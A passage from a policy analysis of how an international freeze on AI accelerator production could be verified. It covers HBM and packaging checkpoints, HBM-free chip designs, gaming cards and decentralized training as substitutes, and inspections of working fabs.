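The companies don't publish these shares, so Epoch AI works backwards from revenue. It divides each designer's accelerator revenue by an average price to estimate how many chips it sold, then adds the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. The next step converts chips into materials. For a chip with one die, the formula is:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

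Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, 70 per cent of them work and 95 per cent of packages succeed. Each wafer then gives about 40 finished chips, so a million chips take 25,000 wafers. A similar formula gives the number of packaging wafers. For HBM, Epoch AI multiplies the gigabytes on each chip by a price per gigabyte, because the best figures for the whole market are in dollars.

Epoch AI estimates total supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical wafer price (about $20,000 at 3 nanometres) and scaling up to include other foundries. For CoWoS it uses analysts' reports that monthly capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. For HBM it starts from Micron's statement that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025.

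Supply grew so fast that timing affects the result. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC printed the dies about 16 weeks before a chip shipped and packaged them about 8 weeks before, so it compares 2025's chips with slightly earlier supply. It gives each uncertain input, such as prices, yields and delays, a range of values, draws from those ranges thousands of times, and uses the median as its estimate.

A later version, with shorter delays and a more detailed treatment of stock, puts AI's share at about 90 per cent of HBM, 87 per cent of CoWoS and 10 per cent of wafers. These figures differ too little from the earlier ones to matter for a freeze. A bigger limitation is that Epoch AI doesn't track Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several other accelerator designers. The remaining tenth of HBM therefore includes their purchases, along with unsold stock and error, so AI's share is probably higher than estimated.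 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes HBM and advanced packaging as produced "almost exclusively" for AI.

### The wafer share in 2026

Accelerators now take far more of the newest wafers. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) put AI at just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output this year and expect 86 per cent in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because they leave out the 5-nanometre family and include the CPUs and network chips in AI data centres. But the direction is clear, since Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3-nanometre processes.

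TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have also grown. According to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), they could reach 180,000 wafers a month early in the fourth quarter of 2026, about a third more than Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025.

A halt on 3-nanometre production would thus mainly affect AI by 2027, whereas in 2025 it would have mainly affected phones and PCs. The newest process is still a poor marker for accelerators, because phone chips and accelerators will soon share one again. Phone designers are moving to 2 nanometres, and AMD is moving the compute dies of its MI400 accelerator there too.

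### Who makes HBM and who packages it

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has been developing its own. HBM is easier to recognise than an accelerator die because each layer of a stack has thousands of through-silicon vias, which are tiny vertical connections through the silicon. In early 2025, BIS made "more than 3000 through-silicon vias per die" one of its tests for advanced DRAM, according to the law firm Cleary. An inspector at a memory plant could look for these vias without knowing what the customer planned to do with the memory.

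TSMC does most of the packaging, at a handful of sites in Taiwan. Its newest large CoWoS site is AP8, a former display factory in Tainan. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) forecasts that AP8 will pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, or about 40 per cent of TSMC's total. Another site, AP7 in Chiayi, will specialise in SoIC, a method of stacking dies directly on top of each other.

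A ban on all advanced packaging would be far too broad. Intel joins several dies in its ordinary laptop and server processors, and AMD uses SoIC to add memory to gaming processors. A ban on packages that contain HBM would affect far fewer products besides AI accelerators: some FPGAs, some chips for large network routers and a few supercomputer processors, such as Fujitsu's A64FX. AMD also sold gaming cards with HBM between 2015 and 2019 but has since gone back to conventional graphics memory. Regulators could license such products one by one because there are so few.

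### What happened when the US restricted HBM

BIS began controlling exports of HBM in December 2024. Its rule covers any stack with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Exporters need a licence to send one to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

The measure clearly separates HBM from other memory. An HBM stack covers about 121 square millimetres, so its threshold is 242 gigabytes a second, or 2 per square millimetre. Nvidia announced a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin but now lists 19.2. Even at the lower figure, each of Rubin's eight stacks delivers 2,400 gigabytes a second, or about 20 per square millimetre. A graphics memory chip on the RTX 5090 delivers 112 gigabytes a second from a package of roughly 170 square millimetres, or about 0.7 per square millimetre.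 Because the rule is based on performance, a manufacturer can't escape it by renaming stacked memory.

The export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to stacks that haven't been packaged with a processor. Once they have been, the rules for finished chips apply instead, which is why Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which contains HBM, to China until April 2025.

Chinese companies used the few weeks before the rule took effect to stock up on HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks in December 2024, enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators, which use four stacks each. Buyers outside Epoch AI's four designers took 36 per cent of the HBM market that quarter and 15 per cent in the next, when the rule was in force.

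HBM stores well, so if governments announced a freeze in advance, companies would rush to stockpile it. Nvidia also keeps some on hand in normal times. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, it had about $1.4 billion of unpackaged HBM in January 2026, roughly two weeks' supply. Checks at packaging plants would catch hoarded stacks as well as new ones, unless the hoarder had its own packaging plant.

### What a packager could verify

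Packagers already certify transistor counts under US export rules, and under a freeze they could also help account for every stack of HBM. An inspector could compare the foundry's records of dies shipped, the memory maker's records of stacks shipped, and the packager's records of finished packages.

Suppose a memory maker sends 10,000 stacks to a packager for a licensed router chip that uses two stacks. The packager should finish nearly 5,000 chips, since mature CoWoS lines lose only 1 to 5 per cent of packages. If it reports only 3,000 chips, about 4,000 stacks are unaccounted for, which is enough for 500 Rubins. The packager would have to show the scrapped parts or explain where the stacks went.

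This check also works on dies the foundry has already printed. But if the foundry kept printing accelerator dies while packagers refused them, the designer could store the dies until the freeze ended or look for a packager outside the agreement.

Chip designers can choose from several packagers. Chiam and colleagues report that the outside packagers ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor have all done CoWoS work, and that Nvidia turned to Amkor for H200s meant for China. Google and Amazon have begun to use EMIB, Intel's own packaging method, for some TPU and Trainium chips. A chip with HBM need not lose performance, for training or for running models, when it is packaged at another plant. A freeze that covered only TSMC's packaging would therefore fail quickly. One that also covered HBM would still work, because these packagers all depend on the same three memory makers.

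### Accelerators that don't need HBM

Some designs avoid the checkpoint altogether, mostly by specialising in one part of the work of running models.

Graphics memory suits the "prefill" stage, in which a model processes the prompt before generating a response. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX for this stage, with 128 gigabytes of the type of memory used in its gaming cards. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists its peak speed as 30 petaflops in 4-bit numbers, compared with 50 for Rubin. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Rubin CPX could force AMD back to the drawing board* reports an estimate that it would cost about a quarter as much to make as Rubin.

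Slow memory is acceptable here, as a rough calculation shows. If the CPX's memory were as fast as the RTX 5090's, the chip could do nearly 17,000 operations in the time it took to read one byte. Each token needs four operations per byte, so the chip would have to process about 4,200 tokens together to use its full computing speed. A long prompt contains enough tokens to do this, but an answer is written one token at a time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new CPX GPU aims to change the game in AI inference* explains that Nvidia meant to leave writing the answer to GPUs with HBM.

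The CPX had disappeared from Nvidia's plans by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has since found that Nvidia revived it for production in early 2027 with 168 gigabytes of HBM4, as 李 reports in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*. The chip's main selling point had been that it didn't need HBM. Under a freeze, the original version would be attractive again, since prefill is more than half of the work of running models by Kuo's estimate.

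Mobile memory offers high capacity but low speed. Qualcomm (2025) announced the AI200, a card that runs AI models and has 768 gigabytes of mobile memory. Qualcomm's *AI200* page lists 43 terabytes for a full rack, about twice as much as a rack of 72 Rubins has. But matching the bandwidth of one Rubin would take 250 phone-sized memory connections. Qualcomm's *AI250* page advertises 133 terabytes a second for the next model. That is seven times Rubin's bandwidth if the figure is for one card, but only a tenth of the Rubin rack's if it is for a whole rack.

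Nvidia now backs Groq's method of keeping a model's weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor die. The Groq 3 came out of a $20 billion deal between the two companies. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second. Its memory is therefore nearly eight times as fast as Rubin's but holds less than a five-hundredth as much. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill eight racks of 256 chips each.

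Nvidia sells the Groq 3 for running models, and Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* notes that the company doesn't present it as a replacement for Rubin. In the standard arrangement, Rubin processes the prompt and the Groq chips generate the answer, so a freeze on HBM would still remove the Rubin half of the system. Samsung makes the Groq 3 on a 4-nanometre process, according to 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026), so the chip wouldn't pass through TSMC's fabs or packaging plants.

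The Groq 3 would also fall just under the TPP limit of 10,000 considered earlier. ServeTheHome reports about 315 petaflops at 8-bit precision for a rack, or 1.23 petaflops per chip, which gives a TPP of roughly 9,800.

Cerebras takes the same idea furthest by making one chip from an entire wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, according to HyperAccel's *Know Your Enemy, Know Yourself Part 5*. It has about 1,100 times Rubin's bandwidth but less than a sixth of its memory. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* reports that the latest system runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed without adding memory.

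Unlike the other designs, Cerebras's WSE-3 can train models as well as run them. Gulf News' *Is this the 'Nvidia killer'?* lists it at 125 petaflops for 16-bit training, against 4 for an H200. But the H200 does only about 1 petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and the WSE-3 figure probably assumes sparsity too. It's fairer to compare whole wafers. One wafer of Rubin's compute dies yields perhaps 15 to 25 working chips, which together do 60 to 100 petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic, though Rubin benefits from a newer process.

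Customers mostly want Cerebras's machines for fast answers. *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) describes a $20 billion agreement to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing power for running models. Nvidia plans on 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, so 750 megawatts would power 300,000 of them. A block on HBM and CoWoS wouldn't affect Cerebras's business, but a foundry could easily recognize its chips because each is the size of a dinner plate.

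| Design | Compared with one Rubin | Main use | Would a block on HBM and HBM packaging stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin CPX, first version | 60 per cent of peak speed; roughly a tenth of the memory bandwidth | Reading prompts | No |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 2.7 times the memory, but much slower | Running models | No |
| Groq 3 | 8 times the bandwidth; 1/576 of the memory; 1/14 of the 8-bit speed | Writing answers | No, but it works alongside Rubin |
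| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1,100 times the bandwidth; under a sixth of the memory | Both; mostly running models | No |
| TPU or Trainium packaged outside TSMC | HBM accelerators of the same general type | Both | Yes, if all packagers and memory makers take part |

### How long the checkpoint would hold

Designers already have a strong reason to abandon HBM. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 60 per cent of what the four companies spent on accelerator components in 2025, and all three makers have effectively sold out. Yet the companies have mostly tried to use less HBM rather than replace it. In August, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia was testing versions of its next accelerator with much less memory. A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from twelve-layer stacks to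 eight-layer ones, so the chip would still use HBM. If the best-funded designer in the industry accepts these costs and delays, HBM must be very hard to replace in a general-purpose accelerator.

A design without HBM now has to compete with Rubin, but under a ban it would only have to be better than nothing. Such designs are already on sale for running models. Nvidia announced full production of one in August 2026, eight months after its December 2025 deal with Groq, though Groq had already done years of work. Training would take longer to adapt. It can tolerate slower memory, but it needs a lot of it, as well as fast links between chips. A new accelerator with graphics memory and links as good as Rubin's would probably take two or three years to design and bring into production.

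A reasonable guess is that a block on HBM and its packaging would stop nearly all new training hardware for about two years and become much weaker by the fourth or fifth year. From the start, it would miss some hardware for running models, initially as much as Samsung can make for Groq and TSMC for Cerebras. The notes to a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting advanced AI, take a similar view. They use large amounts of HBM to identify today's accelerators but warn that designs will change. They propose monitoring die production, testing and server assembly as well as memory and packaging.

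Designs that avoid HBM still need advanced logic dies, so the foundry would have to catch them. It could easily recognize a wafer-scale chip, and it could see the matrix units and fast links of a new accelerator with graphics memory in the design file. The Groq 3 is harder to identify by its memory, because Intel's Xeon 6980P, an ordinary server processor, also has about 500 megabytes of SRAM. To tell them apart, the foundry would have to count the multipliers, since the Groq chip has more than twice the Xeon's TPP.

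## Could the chips that stay legal be used for frontier AI?

Even if foundries caught every accelerator, they would still make hundreds of millions of phone, laptop, car, gaming and server chips a year, all of which can multiply matrices. A narrow freeze works only if these chips are poor substitutes for accelerators. That depends on how many of them it takes to match one accelerator, and on how much performance developers lose when they make many chips work together.

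*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would regulate any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840, so the threshold is 253,440. Chips would count as a group if they share a site, work on the same job, or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second. The limit applies to total capacity because Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips.

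### How many ordinary chips match an H100

The AI unit in a recent premium phone has a TPP of about 280, so 57 phones match the TPP of one H100 and about 900 reach the treaty's limit. The table shows the same calculation for other chips. The laptop chip in the table is AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, whose processor and graphics cores share up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Its TPP is an estimate from AMD's specifications.

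| Chip | TPP | Number equal to one H100 | Number equal to 16 H100s | Memory for each chip, GB | Combined bandwidth of the chips equal to one H100, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A18 Pro, phone | 280 | 57 | 905 | 8 | 3,400 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395, laptop | 1,350 | 12 | 188 | Up to 128 | 3,000 |
| Nvidia Thor, driving computer | About 4,000 | 4 | 63 | Up to 128 | 1,100 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, server CPU | 4,190 | 3.8 | 60 | Up to about 3,000 | 3,200 |
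| RTX 5090, gaming | 6,700 | 2.4 | 38 | 32 | 4,200 |

The phones would be an expensive way to get this much computing power. At $1,000 each, 905 phones would cost nearly twice as much as 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues. But 38 gaming cards at their launch price of $2,000 each would cost only $76,000, plus the cost of the computers to hold them.

### Why the real ratio is worse

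TPP is based on a chip's best number format, but developers usually train models by multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping the running total in 32 bits, which Nvidia's gaming cards do at half speed. In that mode, the RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion operations a second and the H100 performs 989 trillion. It therefore takes 4.7 RTX 5090s to match one H100, and 76 to match 16 H100s. MIRI, a research institute whose staff wrote the draft treaty, similarly says in its *Summary* of the treaty that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

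Memory is another constraint. During training, the chips have to store every weight, along with its latest correction and several running averages. In a common method, this takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 72 billion weights needs about 1,150 gigabytes before the chips store any intermediate results. That would fill the memory of 15 H100s, 36 gaming cards or 144 phones.

In the table, only the driving computers have a combined memory bandwidth far below the H100's 3,350 gigabytes a second. But each chip has fast access only to its own memory, and must wait for results from other chips to arrive over a much slower link.

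Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a model with 8.6 billion weights in which one group of layers passes 671 megabits of intermediate results to the next for every 4,096 tokens of text. An H100's link to its neighbours could move this in about 0.2 milliseconds. A gaming card's PCI Express port would take a little over 1 millisecond, a fast phone cable about 67 milliseconds and a 200-megabit home connection more than 3 seconds. Training also sends a similar amount back.

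An accelerator also uses less power for the same training. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts and an H100 700, so the 4.7 cards that match an H100 in training use nearly four times as much electricity. A phone draws far less power, but it has no fan and slows down when it gets hot, so it can't hold its peak speed for weeks.

More chips also mean more failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. With 57 times as many chips, each as likely to fail as an H100, the run would have stopped about every three minutes. In ordinary training, one broken chip halts all the others, so training on phones would need a different method.

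These problems rule out phones for frontier training. Laptops and driving computers do better on memory, but their links are slow, and a buyer would have to take apart or adapt the product each chip comes in. Server CPUs are more practical because they already sit in data centres with fast networks and plenty of memory. Matching one H100 on paper takes four Xeons, which draw about 2,000 watts, so they would be a costly but workable substitute for a determined government. The gaming card is the closest substitute and the cheapest.

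### What researchers have trained over weak links

Researchers have made surprising progress in training AI models over slow connections. In the simplest method, each machine holds a copy of the model and exchanges corrections with the others after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years over home connections of 60 megabits a second.

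A method called DiLoCo avoids most of that traffic by having each machine train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before it exchanges results. Developers can also send only the largest corrections and round them to a few bits. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and more copies make this worse. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as an ordinary one.

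*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model in these experiments, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The participants compressed their corrections more than 146-fold and alternated 20 minutes of computing with 70 seconds of exchanging results, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. On standard tests the model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens.

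But each site needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, because it had to hold the whole model. The experiment shows that accelerators in different cities can work together. It tells us less about gaming cards, since each site would have needed at least 36 RTX 5090s with good connections between them.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on weaker hardware. They divided the model into seven stages, so that each machine held only a few layers, and compressed the data passing between stages by a factor of about 100. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 outside machines joined and left the run, and 55 per cent of them had an RTX 4090 or 5090. Training on 500 billion tokens took 3 × 10²² operations.

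About 100 GPUs worked on Pluralis-8B at any one time. Their combined 16-bit speed was 39,749 trillion operations a second, the same as 40 H100s. The system processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster, so it did the work of about 25 H100s. It relied partly on stable machines run by the organisers, 24 of which supplied 30 per cent of the computing power.

The 63 per cent measures only speed, not any loss of quality. Avraham and colleagues found that the model learned nearly as well as one trained in a data centre, but they used the same compression for both, so the comparison doesn't show how compression affected quality. They also chose not to add machines to the slowest stage, partly because more copies would have raised the risk of drift. *SPICE* (November 2026) describes a method that addresses this by having each machine send fewer numbers to more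 partners, and reports that it limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

Another approach reduces the memory each machine needs. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a model with 2 billion weights whose specialised parts, called experts, were divided among 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The model performed about as well as centrally trained ones. The approach suits many current models because they also consist of experts, but this test was very small.

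All of these runs used far less computation than frontier runs. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models overall. This implies that a frontier run takes around 6 × 10²⁶ operations, 20,000 times as many as Pluralis-8B took. Finishing such a run in 100 days at Pluralis-8B's efficiency would take about 800,000 GPUs, or nearly 5 million if the sixfold penalty for many copies also applied.

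The computation used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI still doubts that internet training will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't assemble enough hardware. It considers slow connections a smaller obstacle.

A company or government under a freeze could put gaming cards in one building with a fast network instead of connecting them over the internet. It would lose less efficiency than Pluralis-8B did and could replace broken cards immediately. The internet results therefore understate what a well-funded buyer could do with permitted chips.

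### Running a model is much easier

A freeze on accelerators would do much less to stop people running models that already exist. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. They would barely fit on 32 RTX 5090s or eight of the laptops in the table. They would also fit in the memory of one large server.

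Running a model requires less communication than training one because the model generates one token at a time. In a model as wide as Pluralis-8B, each stage passes on only about 20 kilobytes per token, even without compression. A 200-megabit-per-second connection can carry that in less than a millisecond, though the delay between distant machines would add to that time.

Speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Many large models use only a few of their experts for each token, so the hardware reads only part of the weights. If it has to read 32 gigabytes per token, the Xeon's bandwidth would allow up to 26 tokens a second for one user, and a chain of the laptops up to 8. That is fast enough for one person, but an operator with millions of customers would need far more hardware than it would with accelerators.

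Some training resembles running a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well, and most of the computing time goes to producing the attempts. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect spread this work over more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues adapted existing models to new subjects over 200-megabit connections (*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, 2026). Compression made their system more than 40 times faster without reducing the models' performance.

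A freeze would therefore hold back new frontier models much more than the use and improvement of existing ones. Barnett is especially concerned about models that can do AI research, since running them could be enough to produce better methods.

### A year of permitted chips against the existing stock

A freeze on production would also leave in place all the accelerators already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, which excludes gaming GPUs and car chips. Epoch AI put the stock of Nvidia, Google and Amazon devices at 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a unit that makes them easier to compare with permitted chips.

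The permitted chips sold each year would equal roughly two-thirds of the accelerator stock, measured by TPP, before counting laptops, servers and cars. If companies sell 40 million desktop graphics cards a year and the average one matches an RTX 5070, the cards add about 5 million H100-equivalents. Three hundred million premium phones would add slightly more than that.

No developer could use most of that computing power, because it belongs to millions of people who bought it for something else. The largest volunteer project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which on paper equals only about 2,500 H100s.

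A rich buyer could do much better than a volunteer project. If one secretly bought a tenth of the year's graphics cards, the 4 million cards would have a TPP equal to 500,000 H100s, but the slower training mode would halve that. At Pluralis-8B's efficiency, they would match about 160,000 H100s. This is only 1 per cent of the accelerator stock, but more than half the capacity of the largest data centres at the end of 2025, which held about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

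Foundries could also make many more gaming chips if a freeze left production lines idle. With about 40 working dies per wafer, 10,000 wafers a month would yield 4.8 million RTX 5090-class chips a year, equivalent to 2 million H100s by TPP. These cards don't need HBM or CoWoS, though a shortage of graphics memory could limit the number. Anyone enforcing a narrow freeze would thus have to watch for a sudden rise in gaming chip orders, even if every design was legal.

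Early in a freeze, anyone who wanted to train a frontier model would do better to use existing accelerators. But Epoch AI thinks accelerators typically last three to six years, and factories would keep making permitted chips, so those chips would matter more the longer the freeze lasted.

### Limits on ordinary chips

Regulators could close part of this gap with a size-based freeze. A TPP limit of 4,800 would stop the top gaming cards, but 3.3 cards just below the limit would still equal an H100. A limit of 1,600 would raise that number to ten, but it would also hurt ordinary gamers, carmakers and cloud companies.

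Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include restrictions on the bandwidth or delay of links between chips. Gaming cards have no special links, only PCI Express. Slowing PCI Express on graphics cards would probably have little effect on games, but a general limit on it would also slow storage drives and network cards. A limit on all fast links would affect servers with several CPUs.

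A memory limit might work better against gaming cards. Pluralis-8B accepted only GPUs with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, so a 16-gigabyte limit would have excluded every contributor. Most games would still run, but video editors, 3D artists and people who run AI models at home would lose the cards they rely on. Laptops with large memories would need a separate rule.

Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of any unmonitored cluster. The 38 gaming cards that match 16 H100s have about 1,200 gigabytes of memory in total, but one large database server can have more. The limit would have to either count only memory attached to GPUs, which would leave server CPUs unrestricted, or cover a lot of ordinary business equipment.

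Governments could also cap sales of gaming GPUs. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list limits on sales of PCs and gaming GPUs as a possible measure in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They rate its readiness as low, meaning it has no working prototype, and they hope to exempt consumer computers. A cap would raise prices for gamers and small studios, and it wouldn't affect the cards people already own.

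Monitoring large purchases would disturb far fewer people. A seller could report any customer who bought more than about 38 RTX 5090s, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit. This would cover PC makers, universities, film studios and large gaming cafés, most of which could easily explain their orders. But a buyer could evade this by splitting an order among front companies or buying second-hand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar trick, in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies to stay below each one's reporting limit.

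The rule would also need careful wording, because the draft treaty's definition of AI chips includes the neural processing units in phones, and chips on the same site count together. Read literally, the treaty would cover a stadium with 1,000 premium phones in the crowd.

Much of the work on verification does not address the use of legal chips for frontier AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and CPUs out of scope, and only one of the eight proposals they compare would control exports of chips not made for AI. A frontier training run today would take hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, which a buyer would struggle to hide. The sceptic Mueller, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), therefore overstates the current problem in arguing that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of all such computing.

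But the margin is shrinking, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates collected by Barnett. A training run the size of Pluralis-8B could therefore match a 2025 frontier model in about nine years at the slowest rate, or two and a half at the fastest.

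## Would a freeze between rival states have to close whole fabs to be checkable?

The reviews described so far depend on a foundry obeying its own government and on that government wanting the freeze to work. In a freeze between rival states, each would worry that the other's government was helping a foundry to cheat, so neither could rely on the foundry's records alone. Their inspectors would have to either check what the working fabs made or confirm that the fabs had closed.

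### What the proposals would close

Researchers at MIRI have written several of the most detailed plans, which differ in how much production they would stop. Scher and colleagues would let accelerator production continue under an agreement led by the United States and China. Inspectors would track each new chip into a monitored data centre, to prevent dangerous training while keeping today's AI in use. Koopmanschap and Barten take the same approach and would halt production at any fab where inspectors can't track the chips. They regard a halt to all new AI chips as a workable last resort, since the world has only a handful of the necessary fabs, packagers and memory makers.

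In the notes to its draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It also favours monitored production. It calls AI chips and smartphone chips "easily differentiated", which is true, but AI chips are much harder to tell from large gaming chips. If states couldn't monitor production or prevent smuggling, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips. Inspectors would then have to confirm that each fab was making only other chips or had shut down for good, so even the ban might require access to working fabs.

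*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes such a ban as feasible to check. The page presents its ideas as a first draft and doesn't explain how inspectors would tell the chips apart.

Barnett and colleagues describe a "Chip Production Moratorium", which they define as a pause in making "new AI compute". They cite forecasts that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early pause would prevent most of that hardware from being built. They think this could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without any controls on existing chips or research. But they argue that rival states could verify the moratorium "with ease" if nobody makes new cutting-edge chips, which is a broader ban. If only AI chips were banned, fabs could keep making phone chips, but inspectors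 would have to be inside the fabs to check. A ban on all cutting-edge chips would be much easier to check, but it would halt all leading-edge production, including phone chips.

The campaign group PauseAI treats the chip supply chain as the best place to intervene but does not call for closing fabs. In its *Building the Pause Button*, the main controls are licences and firmware that limit what a chip can do. The group considers fab inspections feasible if the host country consents and the inspectors have enough resources. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes production quotas for high-performance AI chips, modelled partly on US quotas for controlled drugs.

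Other advocates would stop production of only the accelerators meant for data centres, arguing that a fab is much harder to hide than a data centre. The strictest would dismantle the whole advanced supply chain. They accept that phones and laptops would stop improving, so that inspectors have less computing power to miss.

Few of these plans discuss fabs in detail. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find fab inspections in three and caps on chip production in two. They list none with both, although Al Ramiah and colleagues do call for factory audits.

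### Inspecting a fab that keeps working

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies tools from nuclear arms control to cutting-edge fabs, as a hypothetical example and not a policy suggestion. The fab would report its chips and machines. Inspectors would check the plant against its declared design, search for undeclared machines, put instruments on the production line, and permanently monitor the exits.

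The number of sites to monitor is manageable. Barnett and colleagues estimate that there are dozens of highly advanced fabs, while Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

Inspectors would start by estimating what the plant could make. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, explain that the lithography machines show which kinds of chip a site can produce. The number of machines and the floor area give a rough upper limit on its output, which inspectors can compare with the declared figure.

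Next, each state would submit a register of the designs its fabs may print, with the die size, highest possible TPP and mask set for each. Masks are convenient to check because their patterns are about four times as large as those on the wafer, and mask makers already scan them for errors against the design. Al Ramiah and colleagues list masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns, among the items to track. Inspectors could compare each new mask with the approved design, give it a serial number and keep it in a store with cameras, which anyone using a secret set would have to evade.

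Wafer counts would help reveal production with hidden masks. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chipmakers to log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping records. The number of blank wafers that enter a fab must equal the total finished, scrapped and still in production.

An obvious way for a fab to cheat is to report good wafers as scrap. If it started 100,000 wafers in a month and reported 1,000 as scrap, those 1,000 could have carried about 20,000 Rubins. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the fab destroy its scrap. Scher and colleagues have a similar rule for AI chips, under which a broken chip counts as working until the treaty body certifies its destruction.

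A simple camera could also check every wafer that leaves. A wafer holds about 600 dies the size of a phone chip but only about 60 the size of an H100, so counting the dies would reveal accelerators made in place of phone chips. But the camera couldn't tell an accelerator from a gaming chip of the same size. To tell those apart, inspectors would need to take samples, possibly midway through production, as Wasil and colleagues suggest.

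Finished wafers would then travel to the packager in sealed containers. The IAEA uses numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and the same kind would suit a box of wafers. At the packaging plant, inspectors could compare the records of dies and memory stacks, as described earlier.

### Comparing finished chips with approved layouts

Security researchers have tested whether an inspector can match a chip to its layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* (2023) describes an experiment with four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. The team had all four layouts but couldn't alter the finished chips, so a colleague made small changes to the layouts. The others had to find the 40 differences between the chips and the layouts without knowing what or where they were.

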